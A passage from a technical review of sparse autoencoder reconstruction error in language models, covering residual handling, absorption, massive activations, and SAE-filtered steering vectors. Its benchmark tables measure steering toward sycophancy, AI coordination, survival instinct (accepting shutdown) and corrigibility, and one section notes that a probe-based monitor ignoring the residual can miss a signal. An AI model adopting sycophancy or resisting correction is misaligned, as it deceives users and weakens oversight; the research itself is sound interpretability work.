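The best argument for adding e back is that a filter that changes no latents then leaves the activation unchanged. With subtraction, a token is altered only if at least one of the dropped latents is active on it, while full replacement alters nearly every token. Keeping e also makes experiments easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested sets of latents it had linked to learning from examples in the prompt. Dropping these latents while keeping e lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by more than would be expected from dropping similarly active latents. If the experiment had also discarded e, poor reconstruction could have caused some of the drop.

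Later layers also use the reconstruction error e. Engels and colleagues replaced activations in a Gemma 2 model with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, then added back different parts of the error. Each part recovered lost prediction quality roughly in proportion to its size, which would not happen if the error were useless noise.

An edit can still harm the model when e is added back. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a refusal latent in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and passed the edited reconstruction plus the error to the next layer. At a clamp value of 10, refusals of unsafe prompts on one benchmark rose from 58 to 91 percent, but accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 82.5 to 70 percent. The model did not refuse any of the problems in the accuracy benchmarks. Because e was intact, the loss must come from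 the edit itself rather than from reconstruction error.

The argument against adding e back is that the filter neither measures nor changes its contents, and e can be large. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent could pass through any edit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the unexplained share on the task prompts ranged from 6 percent at the first layer to 53 percent at layer 22. Dropping every latent at layer 22 and adding e back would leave more than half of the variance in place. If the aim was to remove dangerous knowledge or a gender cue, finding no sign of it in the remaining latents would be weak evidence that it was gone.

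Even without e, removing information takes more latents than preserving it. *AudioSAE* (2026), which studies speech and audio models, trained classifiers on reconstructed activations. For two-way distinctions such as clean versus noisy speech, 10 to 150 of the 6,144 latents captured most of the relevant information. Removing information completely took about 2,000, because a trait such as accent shows up in many separate cues. Keeping only a few latents can therefore be good enough, but dropping only a few probably leaves much of the unwanted content behind.

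Whether to keep the residual depends on where the filter is placed. For a live activation, adding e back is the sensible default, because the later layers need whatever the dictionary missed and have no other source for it. The exception is a filter that must guarantee some content is gone, because subtracting features leaves e in place, and e may still contain that content. For a steering vector, dropping Δe does much less harm, since the model keeps its own residual either way and only part of the steering effect may be lost.

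A monitor doesn't have to choose. A linear probe with weights w gives the activation a score of

w·x + constant = w·x̂ + w·e + constant

so a developer can record w·x̂ and w·e separately. In the two-dimensional example, a probe that reads only the vertical coordinate has w = (0, 1). With one active latent, x̂ contributes 0 to the score and e contributes all 0.5 of it, so a monitor that discarded e would miss the signal entirely.

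It is also possible to keep part of the residual. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, work with image generators and move an activation part of the way toward its reconstruction:

x′ = (1 − β)x + βx̂ = x̂ + (1 − β)e

At β = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at β = 1 the SAE reconstruction fully replaces it. Intermediate values let a developer balance removing the residual e against damaging the model. But β shrinks every part of e by the same factor, so it cannot remove a harmful part while sparing the parts the model needs.

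## What the reconstruction leaves out

The choice between keeping and discarding the unexplained residual depends on what e contains. Most papers describe e with one number, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing x̄ for every token. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports values between 0.01 and 0.18 across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

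Both averages are taken over tokens, so losing rare content barely changes FVU. Suppose a feature adds a component of squared length 4 to the activation on one token in a million, and the SAE misses it every time. The mean squared error rises by 4/1,000,000, or 0.000004. If the average of ‖x − x̄‖² is 100, FVU rises by 0.00000004. But on each token where the feature appears, the squared length of the lost component is 4 percent of that average. The cross-entropy increase is also an average over tokens, so it can hide the same loss.

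FVU also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the model uses that direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which swapping values along the highest-variance direction had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE had devoted 593 latents to that direction, compared with two in an SAE trained to preserve the model's output.

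### How content gets lost

The L1 penalty makes latents too weak. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this effect in a toy model that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions. Refitting the strengths of the active latents, while keeping the same ones active, raised them by 22.5 percent in an L1 SAE and barely changed them in a TopK SAE. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's JumpReLU reconstructions are still about 10 percent shorter than the activations. This can happen even if the latents aren't too weak. If e is perpendicular to x̂, an SAE that misses 19 percent of the activation's squared length will produce a reconstruction 10 percent too short, because 0.9² = 0.81.

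The reconstruction loses rare features because the dictionary has a limited number of latents. A latent for a feature of squared length 4 reduces the mean squared error by 0.004 if the feature appears on one token in a thousand, but only by 0.000004 if it appears on one in a million, so training favors the common feature. A penalty on active latents doesn't cause this, since a latent that rarely activates is rarely penalized. Rare features also have few training examples. Shi and colleagues list 500 million training tokens for a typical SAE on Gemma 2 2B, so a one-in-a-million feature would appear only about 500 times.

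Absorption is harder to notice because it can leave e at zero. Suppose one feature, "starts with S," has the direction w₁, and another, "the word *short*," has the perpendicular direction w₂. The second feature never appears without the first, so the activation is w₁ on most S-words and w₁ + w₂ on *short*. An SAE could use one latent for each direction, with a total strength of 2 on *short*. It could also learn a latent with decoder direction w₁ + w₂ that is active only on *short*, and leave the "starts with S" latent silent there. The reconstruction is equally exact, but the total strength is 1, so the L1 penalty is lower. (This ignores the usual rule that decoder directions have length 1. With that rule the strength is 1.41, which is still lower.)

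Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B. A latent that detected words beginning with S did not activate on *short*, where a latent specific to that word activated instead. When they removed the second latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 logits (the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities). Removing any other latent changed it by no more than 0.5. A filter that dropped the "starts with S" latent would therefore not remove the first-letter information on *short*.

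Splitting causes a similar problem. Shi and colleagues report that at least ten latents in GPT-2 small share a single two-way attribute, the order in which two names appear in a sentence. Each is active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, so a person reading labels could easily miss several. Splitting can happen even when the model has no finer structure. In a simulation with exactly two true features, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. In both absorption and splitting, the full reconstruction may retain everything, and information is lost only when someone selects latents by their labels.

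Dense content is a poor fit for a sparse code. Each latent that represents it uses up a TopK slot or incurs a penalty on nearly every token, so training may leave some of it in e. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the latents that do represent such content, which are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Many come in pairs with opposite directions, because a latent's strength can't be negative and it takes two latents to represent both positive and negative values along a line. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions these latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no dense latents appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how confident the model's next-token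 prediction is. Dropping them because they lack a clear label would remove information the model uses.

Features with more than one dimension cause a geometric error. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE covers the circle with eight evenly spaced directions, one active at a time. A point halfway between two directions is 22.5 degrees from each, so even with the best activation strength the squared error is sin²(22.5°), about 0.15. Sixteen directions reduce the worst case to about 0.04. Adding more latents reduces the error further, but each latent then represents only a narrow range of times, and none represents time of day as a whole.

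The encoder can also fail to activate a latent that the dictionary contains. In Bal's toy model, the SAE had a close match for each of the 22 features that the model represented well, but even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated when their feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 never did. Some failures involved pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, since a latent that can only be positive stays inactive for the opposite feature. Engels and colleagues tested the encoder in a real model by replacing it with a slower search over the same dictionary, using the same number of active latents. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent, so a better encoder would not have recovered most of the reconstruction error e.

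### Very large activations

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have activations with a few enormous values. Early layers produce these values, and later layers use them to make such tokens a default target for attention. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how these values affect SAEs in ten language models. In the middle layers, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most.

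If w₁ is now PC1's share of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (FVU outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so PC1 adds almost nothing to the reported FVU, which is about (1 − w₁) times the FVU outside PC1. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside PC1. The FVU outside PC1 was therefore about 890 times the reported FVU.

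These activations also distort what the SAE learns. A TopK SAE can build PC1 from one latent that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions. For example, the vector (10, 0) equals 8.33 × (0.6, 0.8) + 8.33 × (0.6, −0.8). A filter that drops the second latent leaves (5, 6.67), which has a vertical component that the original activation lacked. Delisle and Tan found this kind of cancellation in practice. In four models, removing only the part of an important latent that lay outside PC1 did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latent. The latents that built PC1 also varied between training runs. In the five most affected models, on average about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run.

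To remedy this, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from the activation before passing it through the SAE, then add it back afterward. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent on the other models they tested. Someone with an existing SAE can instead identify the latents that point even slightly along PC1, which make up between 0.7 and 4 percent of those in use, and avoid dropping them one at a time.

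### The "dark matter" study

Engels and colleagues call the reconstruction error e the SAE's "dark matter" and measured how much of it can be predicted from the activation. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through each model and left out each passage's first 200 or so tokens, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 and tested them on the other 97,000.

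One regression predicted the squared length of e from the activation:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + constant

The prediction's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was between 0.70 and 0.95 for nearly all the SAEs, and Engels and colleagues summarize it as over 90 percent. Predictions from the token's identity, the activation's length or the number of active latents were much worse, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

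Another regression predicted the whole vector:

e ≈ Bx + constant

where B is a matrix. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, or about half in their summary. The regression was not simply undoing shrinkage. If it were, its predictions would point almost exactly along x, but their cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5. Shi and colleagues add that this R² is an average over coordinates that gives each coordinate equal weight, so "half of e" is not exactly half of its squared length.

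Engels and colleagues call the part of the SAE's error that Bx captures the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. Wider SAEs had less linear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, but fell when L0 rose. At some other layers it also fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

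The tokens that small SAEs reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that larger SAEs reconstructed badly. The error on a token in a small SAE, multiplied by a constant, was a good prediction of the error in a larger one. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the total as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317)

where M is the number of latents. This gives about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million. The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs they tested, so it doesn't prove that no dictionary could do better.

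They suggest that e is the sum of features the SAE has not learned, dense content that no sparse code can represent, and errors the SAE introduces. On this account, the linear error is mostly unlearned features and dense content, and the nonlinear error is mostly the errors the SAE introduces. They tested the idea by treating SAE reconstructions as if they were activations, hiding some of the latents, and adding known amounts of random noise to the input or the output. The regression estimates correlated with the two amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The same test on sums of random vectors failed even with no noise added, so the method depends on assumptions about how real features are arranged.

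Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.54 for the SAE trained on the linear error and 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error. This difference is in the direction they expected but small, and neither SAE explained half the variance in its target. The latents of the linear-error SAE were also about 5 percentage points easier for a language model to explain.

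### Whether the residual is noise

The vector regression does not by itself show that e contains anything useful. Suppose 1,000 of an activation's dimensions held all the signal and the rest held only white noise. A perfect filter would keep the 1,000 and discard the others. The discarded part would be a fixed linear function of x, so a regression would predict it with an R² of 1, even though it was all noise.

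The length regression is stronger evidence. White noise has about the same squared length on every token, and its small random variations don't correlate with any linear function of the activation, so R² would be near zero if the error were white noise. An R² of 0.70 or more means that the amount missing depends on the content of the text. A filter that discards e therefore loses more on particular kinds of tokens, and the evidence from larger SAEs suggests that a wider dictionary will mostly reconstruct the same ones poorly.

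Some of e may still resemble noise. Gao and colleagues, who also needed a constant term to fit their SAEs' errors, suggested that activations contain an unstructured component. When they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data, the error fell much more slowly with width than it did on GPT-2 small's activations, with an exponent of about −0.04 instead of −0.26. With those exponents, making the dictionary ten times wider cuts the width-dependent error by about 9 percent on random data and 45 percent on real activations. An unstructured component would therefore look like a floor. But dense content that the model uses could produce the same floor, so a scaling curve can't be used to distinguish the two.

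The part of e that comes from the SAE's errors is not safe to discard either, because adding it back corrects those errors, as in the two-dimensional example.

### The dispute over "pathological" errors

If e were harmless noise, replacing x with x̂ should change the model's output no more than moving x the same distance in a random direction. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens. He called the errors pathological because the SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as a random change of the same size, measured by KL divergence (the difference between two probability distributions).

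The comparison depends on how the random directions are chosen. Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely, so most of each vector lay along directions in which the activations hardly vary. If the model is less sensitive to those directions, almost any realistic error will look harmful by comparison.

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, 2024) had already used random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. But it moved each activation toward another one, which also subtracts part of the original. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that this subtraction inflates the effect. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two other activations, either real or random with matching covariance, and scaled it to the length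 of e. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

The gap mostly closed against this baseline. At layer 6, SAE reconstructions and the new random changes had nearly the same effect. Engels and colleagues cite the result as showing that the gap disappears, but Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious and report considerable variation between layers, which they don't explain.

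The reply shows that SAE errors are harmful, but not unusually so for their size. Replacing x with x̂ does about as much harm as adding an equally long difference between two unrelated activations, which is itself damaging. This rules out treating the error e as white noise, but random noise with the right covariance would explain the result as well as meaningful content would.

A grammar test gives more direct evidence that e carries content. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate go." The researchers took e from a sentence with the other verb form and inserted it into the original, which raised the model's score for the other verb. So e carried information about the particular sentence. They did not separate the linear and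 nonlinear parts of e, so the result doesn't show which part held that information.

### Newer SAE collections

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 still show substantial residuals. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that SAEs explained an average of 77.6 percent of the variance across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 86.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The same reconstructions recovered 98 to 99 percent of the models' prediction quality, on a scale where 0 is the result of removing the activation altogether. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a narrower domain, clinical text, left a smaller error, but a larger share of that error was nonlinear.

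Delisle and Tan's measurements make some of the older figures more trustworthy than the newer ones. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the median FVU outside PC1 was only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total FVU, so very large activations probably did not distort the dark matter study much. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's later collection, the FVU outside PC1 was about 2.1 times the total. For Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, it was 98.8 times the total, but only about 1.03 times after Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded such activations from training, so its SAEs may work well on ordinary tokens, but a filter that runs on every token will also apply them to the extreme activations.

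## Filtering a steering vector

Filtering a steering vector is less risky than filtering a live activation and has a clearer purpose, which is to reduce sampling error. Several groups have reported gains, but many of these are differences of only a few test prompts. Wang and colleagues gained more from adding directions to the vector than from removing them.

### The procedure

Most methods follow the same steps:

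1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the target behavior, usually the same question with opposite answers.
2. Run the model on each text, record the activation at one layer (usually on the last token), and encode it with the SAE.
3. Score each latent by how well it separates the positive texts from the negative ones.
4. Select the latents with the highest scores, or those whose text descriptions fit the behavior.
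5. Decode the selected latents to rebuild each activation, with or without the unexplained residual e.
6. Subtract the average rebuilt negative activation from the average rebuilt positive one.
7. Try several steering strengths α and keep the one that changes the behavior most without spoiling the text.

Steps 5 and 6 together sum Δzᵢdᵢ over the selected latents, plus Δe if the developer keeps the residual. The layer, score, number of latents and α are settings to tune. A developer who tunes them on the same prompts used to measure the final success rate will overestimate how well the vector works.

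### Why encoding the finished vector misleads

A simpler approach is to compute the ordinary steering vector first and pass only that vector through the SAE. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B with a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) built from 340 pairs. They also encoded a vector of zeros and got nearly the same result. The strongest latent had a strength of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and four of the top five latents were the same. The steering vector's encoding therefore mostly reflected the constants in the encoder.

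One cause is that steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the encoder's constants outweigh the dot products. Stretching the vector to a normal length doesn't solve the problem, because activations also have components that are present on every text, which the encoder's constants are meant to cancel. For example, suppose ordinary activations score about −80 for some latent and the encoder adds 80. A positive text that scores −78 gets a strength of 2 and a negative text that scores −80 gets 0, so the codes differ by 2. Subtracting the activations first also leaves a score of 2, but the encoder then adds 80, giving a strength of 82. The subtraction has already removed the shared component that the constant was meant to cancel, and rescaling can't restore it.

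Negative strengths cause another error. Of the latents active on positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2 percent were stronger on the negative ones. Their true coefficients in the steering vector are negative, but the encoder can't output negative values, so it outputs zero. It may also activate a different latent. Mayne and colleagues found one latent that was strong only on negative prompts and another that was rarely active on either kind. Their directions had a cosine similarity of −0.82, so subtracting the first was similar to adding the second, and the encoder activated the second latent.

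As a remedy, Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each text's activation separately and then subtracting the codes. The SAE then encodes only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. But each pair requires two encodings, so the SAE introduces errors twice.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that these problems explain some disappointing earlier results. Kharlapenko and colleagues had encoded task vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model perform a task such as translation. The reconstructed vectors did much worse than the originals on tasks including English-to-Spanish translation. To clean up a task vector, Kharlapenko and colleagues instead started from the encoder's output and optimized the latents' strengths. This avoids relying on the encoder's constants, but such a method still needs a way to handle negative coefficients.

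### When fewer directions give a better vector

Restricting a steering vector to a few directions removes the sampling error in all other directions, but it also removes any part of the true vector in those directions. Whether this helps depends on the number of pairs used to estimate the vector.

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and each pair's difference is the true vector plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The true vector is the one that unlimited pairs would give, and its length is 5. Averaging over 50 pairs leaves noise with a squared length of about 4,096/50, or 82, compared with 25 for the true vector. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true vector is about

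5 / √(25 + 4,096/50) = 0.48

Now suppose the developer keeps only the part of the estimate that lies in 20 perpendicular directions, and these contain a part of the true vector with length 3. The squared length of the noise falls to 20/50, or 0.4. The dot product of the filtered estimate with the true vector is about 3² = 9, so the cosine is

9 / (5 × √(9 + 20/50)) = 0.59

Adding more pairs hardly improves the filtered vector. Even without noise, its cosine with the true vector would be 3/5 = 0.6, because the filter removes directions that hold 16 of the true vector's 25 units of squared length. The raw estimate keeps improving as pairs are added, and its cosine exceeds the filtered vector's at about 89 pairs.

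| Pairs | Raw vector | Restricted to 20 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 89 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The crossover is sensitive to how much of the true vector the directions hold. If that part had length 4.5 instead of 3, the filtered vector would have a cosine of 0.89 at 50 pairs, and the raw vector would need about 690 pairs to match the filtered one.

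The result also depends heavily on the assumption of equal noise in every coordinate, which real activations violate. If the noise occupied only 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, including the 20 that the developer keeps, the raw vector would have a cosine of 0.85 with the true vector at 50 pairs, and it would be closer to the true vector than the filtered one from about 8 pairs onward. The calculation also assumes that a vector closer to the true one steers better and that the directions are perpendicular, which is not true of an SAE's directions.

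Most importantly, it assumes that the developer didn't use the same pairs to choose the directions. Choosing the directions with the largest measured differences also favors those with the largest errors. If all 4,096 coordinates contained only noise, the 20 largest would have a combined squared length of about 3.9 at 50 pairs, nearly ten times the 0.4 expected for 20 directions fixed in advance. A developer can avoid this by choosing latents on half of the pairs and estimating their strengths on the other half. Estimating from 25 pairs instead of 50 lowers the filtered cosine only from 0.587 to 0.575, although choosing from 25 pairs may also lead to worse latents.

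Any systematic quirk of the dataset counts as part of the true vector here, so removing one could improve steering at any sample size.

### Selecting latents by how well they separate the examples

Zhao and colleagues call their method SDCV, for Sparse Autoencoder-Denoised Concept Vectors, and published it in two versions. The May 2025 version keeps the k latents with the largest differences in average strength:

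|z̄ᵢ⁺ − z̄ᵢ⁻|

The later version, which appeared in March 2026, divides this difference by the sum of the latent's variances on the two sets:

|z̄ᵢ⁺ − z̄ᵢ⁻| / (varᵢ⁺ + varᵢ⁻)

The later score is lower for latents whose strengths vary a lot within each set. Because it divides by variances instead of standard deviations, it also depends on the latent's scale. If all of a latent's strengths double, the later score halves, whereas the earlier score doubles. The later version multiplies the selected latents by a factor m instead of deleting the others.

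Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviors, with 290 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They steered the model on 50 open-ended questions per behavior, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Their success rate is the number of desired answers with steering minus the number without it, divided by 50. The table gives their May 2025 results, in percent, for differences in means on Llama-3.1-8B. They tried four values of k from 1,000 to 10,000, and the last column averages over all four.

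| Behavior | Plain vector | Filtered, best k | Filtered, average over k |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 38 | 46 | 40.5 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 29 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 26 | 22.5 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 22 | 19 |
| Myopic reward | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 13.5 |

With the best k for each behavior, filtering raised the success rate by an average of 6 points, but averaged over all four values of k, the gain was only about 2 points, equivalent to one prompt. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from picking the best of four results after seeing them. Using a k of 1,000 for every behavior would have raised the average success rate by 3.7 points, while a k of 5,000 would have lowered it slightly.

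SDCV did worse with linear probes. The filtered probe vectors averaged about 3 points below the unfiltered ones across the four values of k, mainly because AI coordination fell from 24 percent to between 4 and 12 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training a probe is less stable than taking a difference in means.

For the later version, Zhao and colleagues report gains of 4 to 16 percent across the six behaviors, with the answers staying on topic. On 50 prompts, 4 to 16 points is a difference of two to eight prompts. This version has two settings to search, k and m, so the best combination is more likely to look good by luck.

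Zhao and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test of whether the unselected latents were harmful. They put these latents back into the rebuilt activations at increasing multiples of their original strength, up to about 12, and computed a new steering vector each time. Success generally fell as the multiple rose, though not for every behavior and value of k. This is weak evidence that the latents were noise, because a vector that contains any large group of latents at 12 times their original strength will point mostly along that group. Steering would then suffer even if the latents were useful at their original strength. Comparing the plain and filtered vectors is a more direct test because it removes the latents without amplifying them first.

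In the sample-size example, the raw vector would be better than the filtered one with several hundred pairs, but SDCV removes much less than the filter in that example. The May 2025 version kept the residual and at least 1,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, which limits both how much error it can remove and how much of the true vector it can lose.

### Selecting latents by their descriptions

Wang and colleagues designed their method, SAE-RSV, for small datasets. With only 50 pairs, a score can easily select latents for punctuation or common words, so the method also uses each latent's text description.

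Wang and colleagues begin with the latents that are stronger on average in the positive texts than in the negative ones, and use GPT-4o-mini to accept or reject each one based on its description. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini accepted an average of 7.6 latents per behavior and rejected 104. For myopic reward, a preference for immediate gains, it accepted latents described as "themes related to urgency and limited time" and rejected latents for numeric values and for government. Wang and colleagues then combine the rejected latents into a noise vector.

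They then look for relevant latents that the 50 pairs missed. They turn all the descriptions into text embeddings and search for latents whose descriptions resemble the accepted ones more than the rejected ones. After another check for relevance, they average the decoder directions of these latents to obtain a useful vector. The final steering vector is

v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

where v is the ordinary difference in means.

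The noise vector weights each rejected latent by its strength on the positive texts, but the latent's contribution to v depends on the difference between its strengths on the positive and negative texts. Subtracting the noise vector therefore does not remove exactly what the rejected latents contributed to v. Suppose one rejected latent averages 5.0 on the positives and 4.9 on the negatives, and another averages 1.0 on the positives and 0 on the negatives. The first contributes 0.1 to v and the second contributes 1.0, but the first has five times the weight in the noise vector. As a result, the subtraction can push the model away from a latent that was almost equally strong in both sets.

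Wang and colleagues tested five behaviors on 50 questions each. Their success rate is the share of answers that show the behavior, so it includes answers that would have shown it without steering. The table gives the results in percent.

| Behavior | No steering | Plain vector | Noise subtracted | Useful directions added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| Corrigibility | 88 | 86 | 90 | 94 | 98 |
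| Hallucination | 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Myopic reward | 24 | 34 | 38 | 40 | 44 |
| Survival instinct | 72 | 78 | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Average | 37.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 56.4 |

(Despite its name, the "survival instinct" score counts answers in which the model accepts being shut down.)

The full method raised sycophancy from 20 to 34 percent of answers (from 10 to 17 out of 50). If the two sets of answers were independent samples, this difference would be about 1.6 standard errors, which suggests a real effect but could be chance. The results for the other behaviors point the same way, which makes a real effect more likely.

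Filtering accounts for about a third of the total gain. Subtracting the noise vector alone raised the success rate by 3.6 points on average, or nine more successful answers out of 250. Adding the useful vector alone raised it by 7.2 points. The subtraction also made the text slightly more repetitive, while the addition made it slightly more varied.

Wang and colleagues tuned the three scaling factors and the number of latents separately for each behavior, which probably inflates the gains. For corrigibility, they report results for 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃. Raising α₂ from 3 to 20 with α₃ at its lowest value increased success only from 86 to 88 percent. Raising α₃ over the same range with α₂ at its lowest value increased success from 86 to 96 percent.

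The SAE-RSV experiments also varied the amount of sycophancy data. With 10 samples, SAE-RSV matched a plain steering vector computed from 1,000, and its relative advantage stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. If SAE-RSV mainly removed sampling error, that advantage should have shrunk, as in the sample-size example. The gain may instead come from the added directions, or from removing quirks of the dataset that more data would not average out.

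### Whether the scores find the latents that steer

Step 3 of the procedure assumes that a latent that separates the examples well will also change the model's behavior when a developer adds its direction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four ways of selecting latents. One picks latents by the difference in their average strength, another by the difference in how often they are active, and a third requires both differences to be large. The fourth uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a latent's strength reduces uncertainty about the model's behavior.

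They built steering vectors from the selected latents without the residual and compared them with plain differences in means. The knowledge-conflict task tests how the model handles conflicting sources of information. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five random seeds, with the range across the four rules.

| Task | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, selected latents | Gemma-2-2B, plain | Gemma-2-2B, selected latents |
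|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 68.5–70.0 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Sentiment | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Detoxification | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 |

This is stronger evidence for selecting latents than the SDCV results, because it doesn't depend on one run. The gains were large on Llama-2-7B but small on Gemma-2-2B, where all four rules did slightly worse than the plain vector on knowledge conflicts. Some of the gains came with less fluent text. These vectors weight a latent by its average strength on the set where it is stronger, not by the difference between the sets, so they aren't simply filtered differences in means.

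Liu and colleagues found that using more latents did not keep improving the results. On Gemma-2-2B, selecting ten times as many lowered detoxification success by 1.4 to 3.3 points. They also replaced half of the top 100 latents with random choices from lower in the ranking and repeated this 32 times. Some of these mixed sets beat the original top 100, but this is weaker evidence against the ranking than it may seem, because the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single result even when the sets are equally good.

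The top latents for detoxification included some that were obviously relevant, such as one for strong frustration or anger, and others that were not, such as one for medical test results. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to feature splitting, which can put one fragment of a concept near the top of the ranking and a similar fragment far below it. They therefore fill part of the selection with latents whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. This improved every rule on both models and all three tasks, but by less than 2 points in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

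*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more basic reason such scores can fail. A score computed from ordinary texts describes how latents and outputs vary together on those texts. If steering moves the activation in a direction along which activations never varied on those texts, the scores contain no information about how the model will respond.

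Guo and colleagues propose using the gradient instead. If F(x) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and an edit adds Δ(x) to the activation, then the predicted effect is

the average over prompts of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient ∇F. The result, called the edit's attribution, was compared with predictions from a linear regression of the output on a latent's score. The tests used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers.

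In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9 percent of the time. Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 percent. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, but the wider results agree with it. The typical attribution of a steering edit was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent as large as the regression coefficient. When they removed single latents, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where there was one, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the regression. (They counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the regression often made one because it read only the final token.)

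Sets of latents chosen by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, and in most cases than sets chosen by differences in means, the score used in the first version of SDCV. But a gradient describes only small changes. It still worked well when Guo and colleagues steered by a latent's highest observed strength, but failed for most latents at five times that amount. Strong steering can go even further, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The tasks also had short, known answers, whereas sycophancy in a long reply has no single log-probability to differentiate. The gradient is therefore best for narrowing down the candidates before testing them at the intended strength.

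### Vectors made from a handful of latents

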